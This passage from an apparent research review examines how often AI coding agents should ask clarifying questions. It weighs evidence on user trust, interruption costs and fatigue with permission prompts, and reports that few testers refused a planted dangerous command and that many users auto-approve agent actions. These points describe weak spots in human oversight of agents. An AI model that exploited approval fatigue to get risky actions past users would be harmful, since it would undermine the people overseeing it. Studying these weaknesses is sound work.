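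In a separate comparison, participants rated "trust and comfort" lower with reflective questions than with either written explanations or the charts. This is weak evidence for the text's version, because each group had only 18 people.

Even if trust did fall, the result doesn't conflict with Zheng and colleagues' result, because the questions had different purposes. "Which plan do you mean?" asks for a fact that only the user knows, which the agent uses to produce a better result. The AI asks a reflective question, such as "Have you considered how much sugar is in the sauce?", to encourage the user to look for faults in a suggestion it has already made, not to get missing information.

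Reflective questions didn't significantly improve the accuracy of people's decisions, so there is no good evidence that making people more sceptical of the AI was useful. More scepticism could have helped, because people relied on the AI too much. When its suggestion was wrong, people who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

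Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, is the largest source on behaviour outside the laboratory. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The rate at which it asked rose faster with task complexity than the rate at which people interrupted it.

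Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for these stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it a technical detail it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
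| To get missing logins or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In almost a third of the interruptions, users gave Claude information or a correction, and a well-timed question might have prevented some of these. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude stops at the right moments, and it acknowledges that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary.

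People also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that users gradually trust Claude more and move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

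That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. Claude Code required approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the tool may have given up long before their 750th session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

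The figures are even weaker evidence that questions cause trust. Claude asks more on complex tasks, so users who get many questions also have harder work, a different chance of success and perhaps more experience. To isolate the effect of the questions, Anthropic would have to randomly vary how often Claude asks and compare what users do next.

Usage logs can also make careful checking look like inactivity. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who dealt with a hidden defect spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading the code. Those who missed the defect spent 43% of their time not typing.

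A newer report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users evidently still make most of the decisions that clarifying questions tend to be about, but the report doesn't show how they feel about being asked.

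### What happens after fifty prompts

The best recent evidence on user fatigue is about approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

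Anthropic published these figures to argue for a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. The refusal rate was only 17% early on, so approval prompts offered little protection even before anyone got tired.

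Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user's settings had approved the action automatically. Some users had accepted this risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative, for instance showing a command but not its effect on the user's files.

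It isn't clear how much of this applies to clarifying questions. A user can approve a command without reading it, but can't answer "Music, storage or news?" without at least looking at the options. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people pay more attention when they have a real choice to make.

A question with a recommended answer falls between an open question and an approval request. If an agent asks 50 of them, users might click through as carelessly as they would through 50 approval requests.

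### The cost of an interruption

The cost rule used 2 minutes per question, mostly for reading and answering it. A question that interrupts other work also takes the time the user needs to find their place again.

*Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching* (Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans, 2001) compared people who alternated between two tasks with people who repeated one. Participants sorted geometric objects by different rules or solved different kinds of arithmetic problems. Switching took extra time, and it took longer when the next task was complex. If the same is true of agents' questions, users lose little time turning to a simple question but may lose more returning to difficult work. The laboratory tasks were short and artificial, so the results don't show how many minutes a developer loses when an agent interrupts with a question.

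Research on more realistic work gives conflicting results. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They seemed to make up for the interruptions by working faster, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. It made no difference whether the interruption was related to the task. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that interruptions lengthened completion times and had no effect on stress.

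Neither study involved an AI agent, and an agent's question often doesn't interrupt the user. A customer who has just typed "Cancel my subscription" is looking at the screen and expects a reply. But a developer who left an agent running an hour ago and is now writing something else has to stop and remember what the agent was doing.

If that means a question takes 10 minutes of the developer's time instead of 2, and a wrong guess still wastes 30, the developer's agent should ask only when it is less than 67% sure, while the customer's should ask whenever it is less than 93% sure.

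### Claims about too many questions

Designers often warn that too many questions will erode users' trust. The tianpan.co blog post *AI Clarification Dialogues That Actually Converge* (2026) asserts that repeated questions signal to users that the system doesn't understand them, and that the damage compounds. It claims that users then start putting every possible detail into their first message. This may well happen, but none of the studies described here has tested it.

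Zheng and colleagues tested two questions per decision, all relevant and easy to answer, and found no loss of trust. They chose the questions carefully because poor ones might have put people off, so the result doesn't cover agents that ask about things they could have looked up. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), a study of questions in search engines, states that badly written questions frustrate users. Its own analysis looked at which features of a question go with satisfaction and found that specific questions work better than generic ones.

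Researchers have measured how many questions people will answer, though this does not measure trust. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had people search for a product using a system that asked them questions about it. Participants answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and most continued until they reached the product. Some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% of participants found the system helpful.

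When people described a picture to the assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues trained, they stopped after about three questions. The two studies used very different tasks, so a single limit on questions is unlikely to suit every agent. In the product study, 12% to 17% of the answers contradicted the product's description, so users who are willing to answer aren't always accurate.

Some evidence suggests that people like being asked questions even when it doesn't help. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey of research on search, describes a study of spoken clarifying questions in which users had a better experience even when the system performed no better. A developer who relied on satisfaction scores could therefore end up with an agent that asks useless questions.

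The evidence that repetition wears people down comes from permission prompts, which people pay less attention to as they see more of them. None of these studies compared people's trust in the same agent after one, three or ten clarifying questions. An experiment could randomly assign the number of questions, give everyone an equally good result, and plant an error in some of the results. Researchers could then test whether people who had answered ten questions trusted the agent less, and whether they were better or worse at catching its mistakes.
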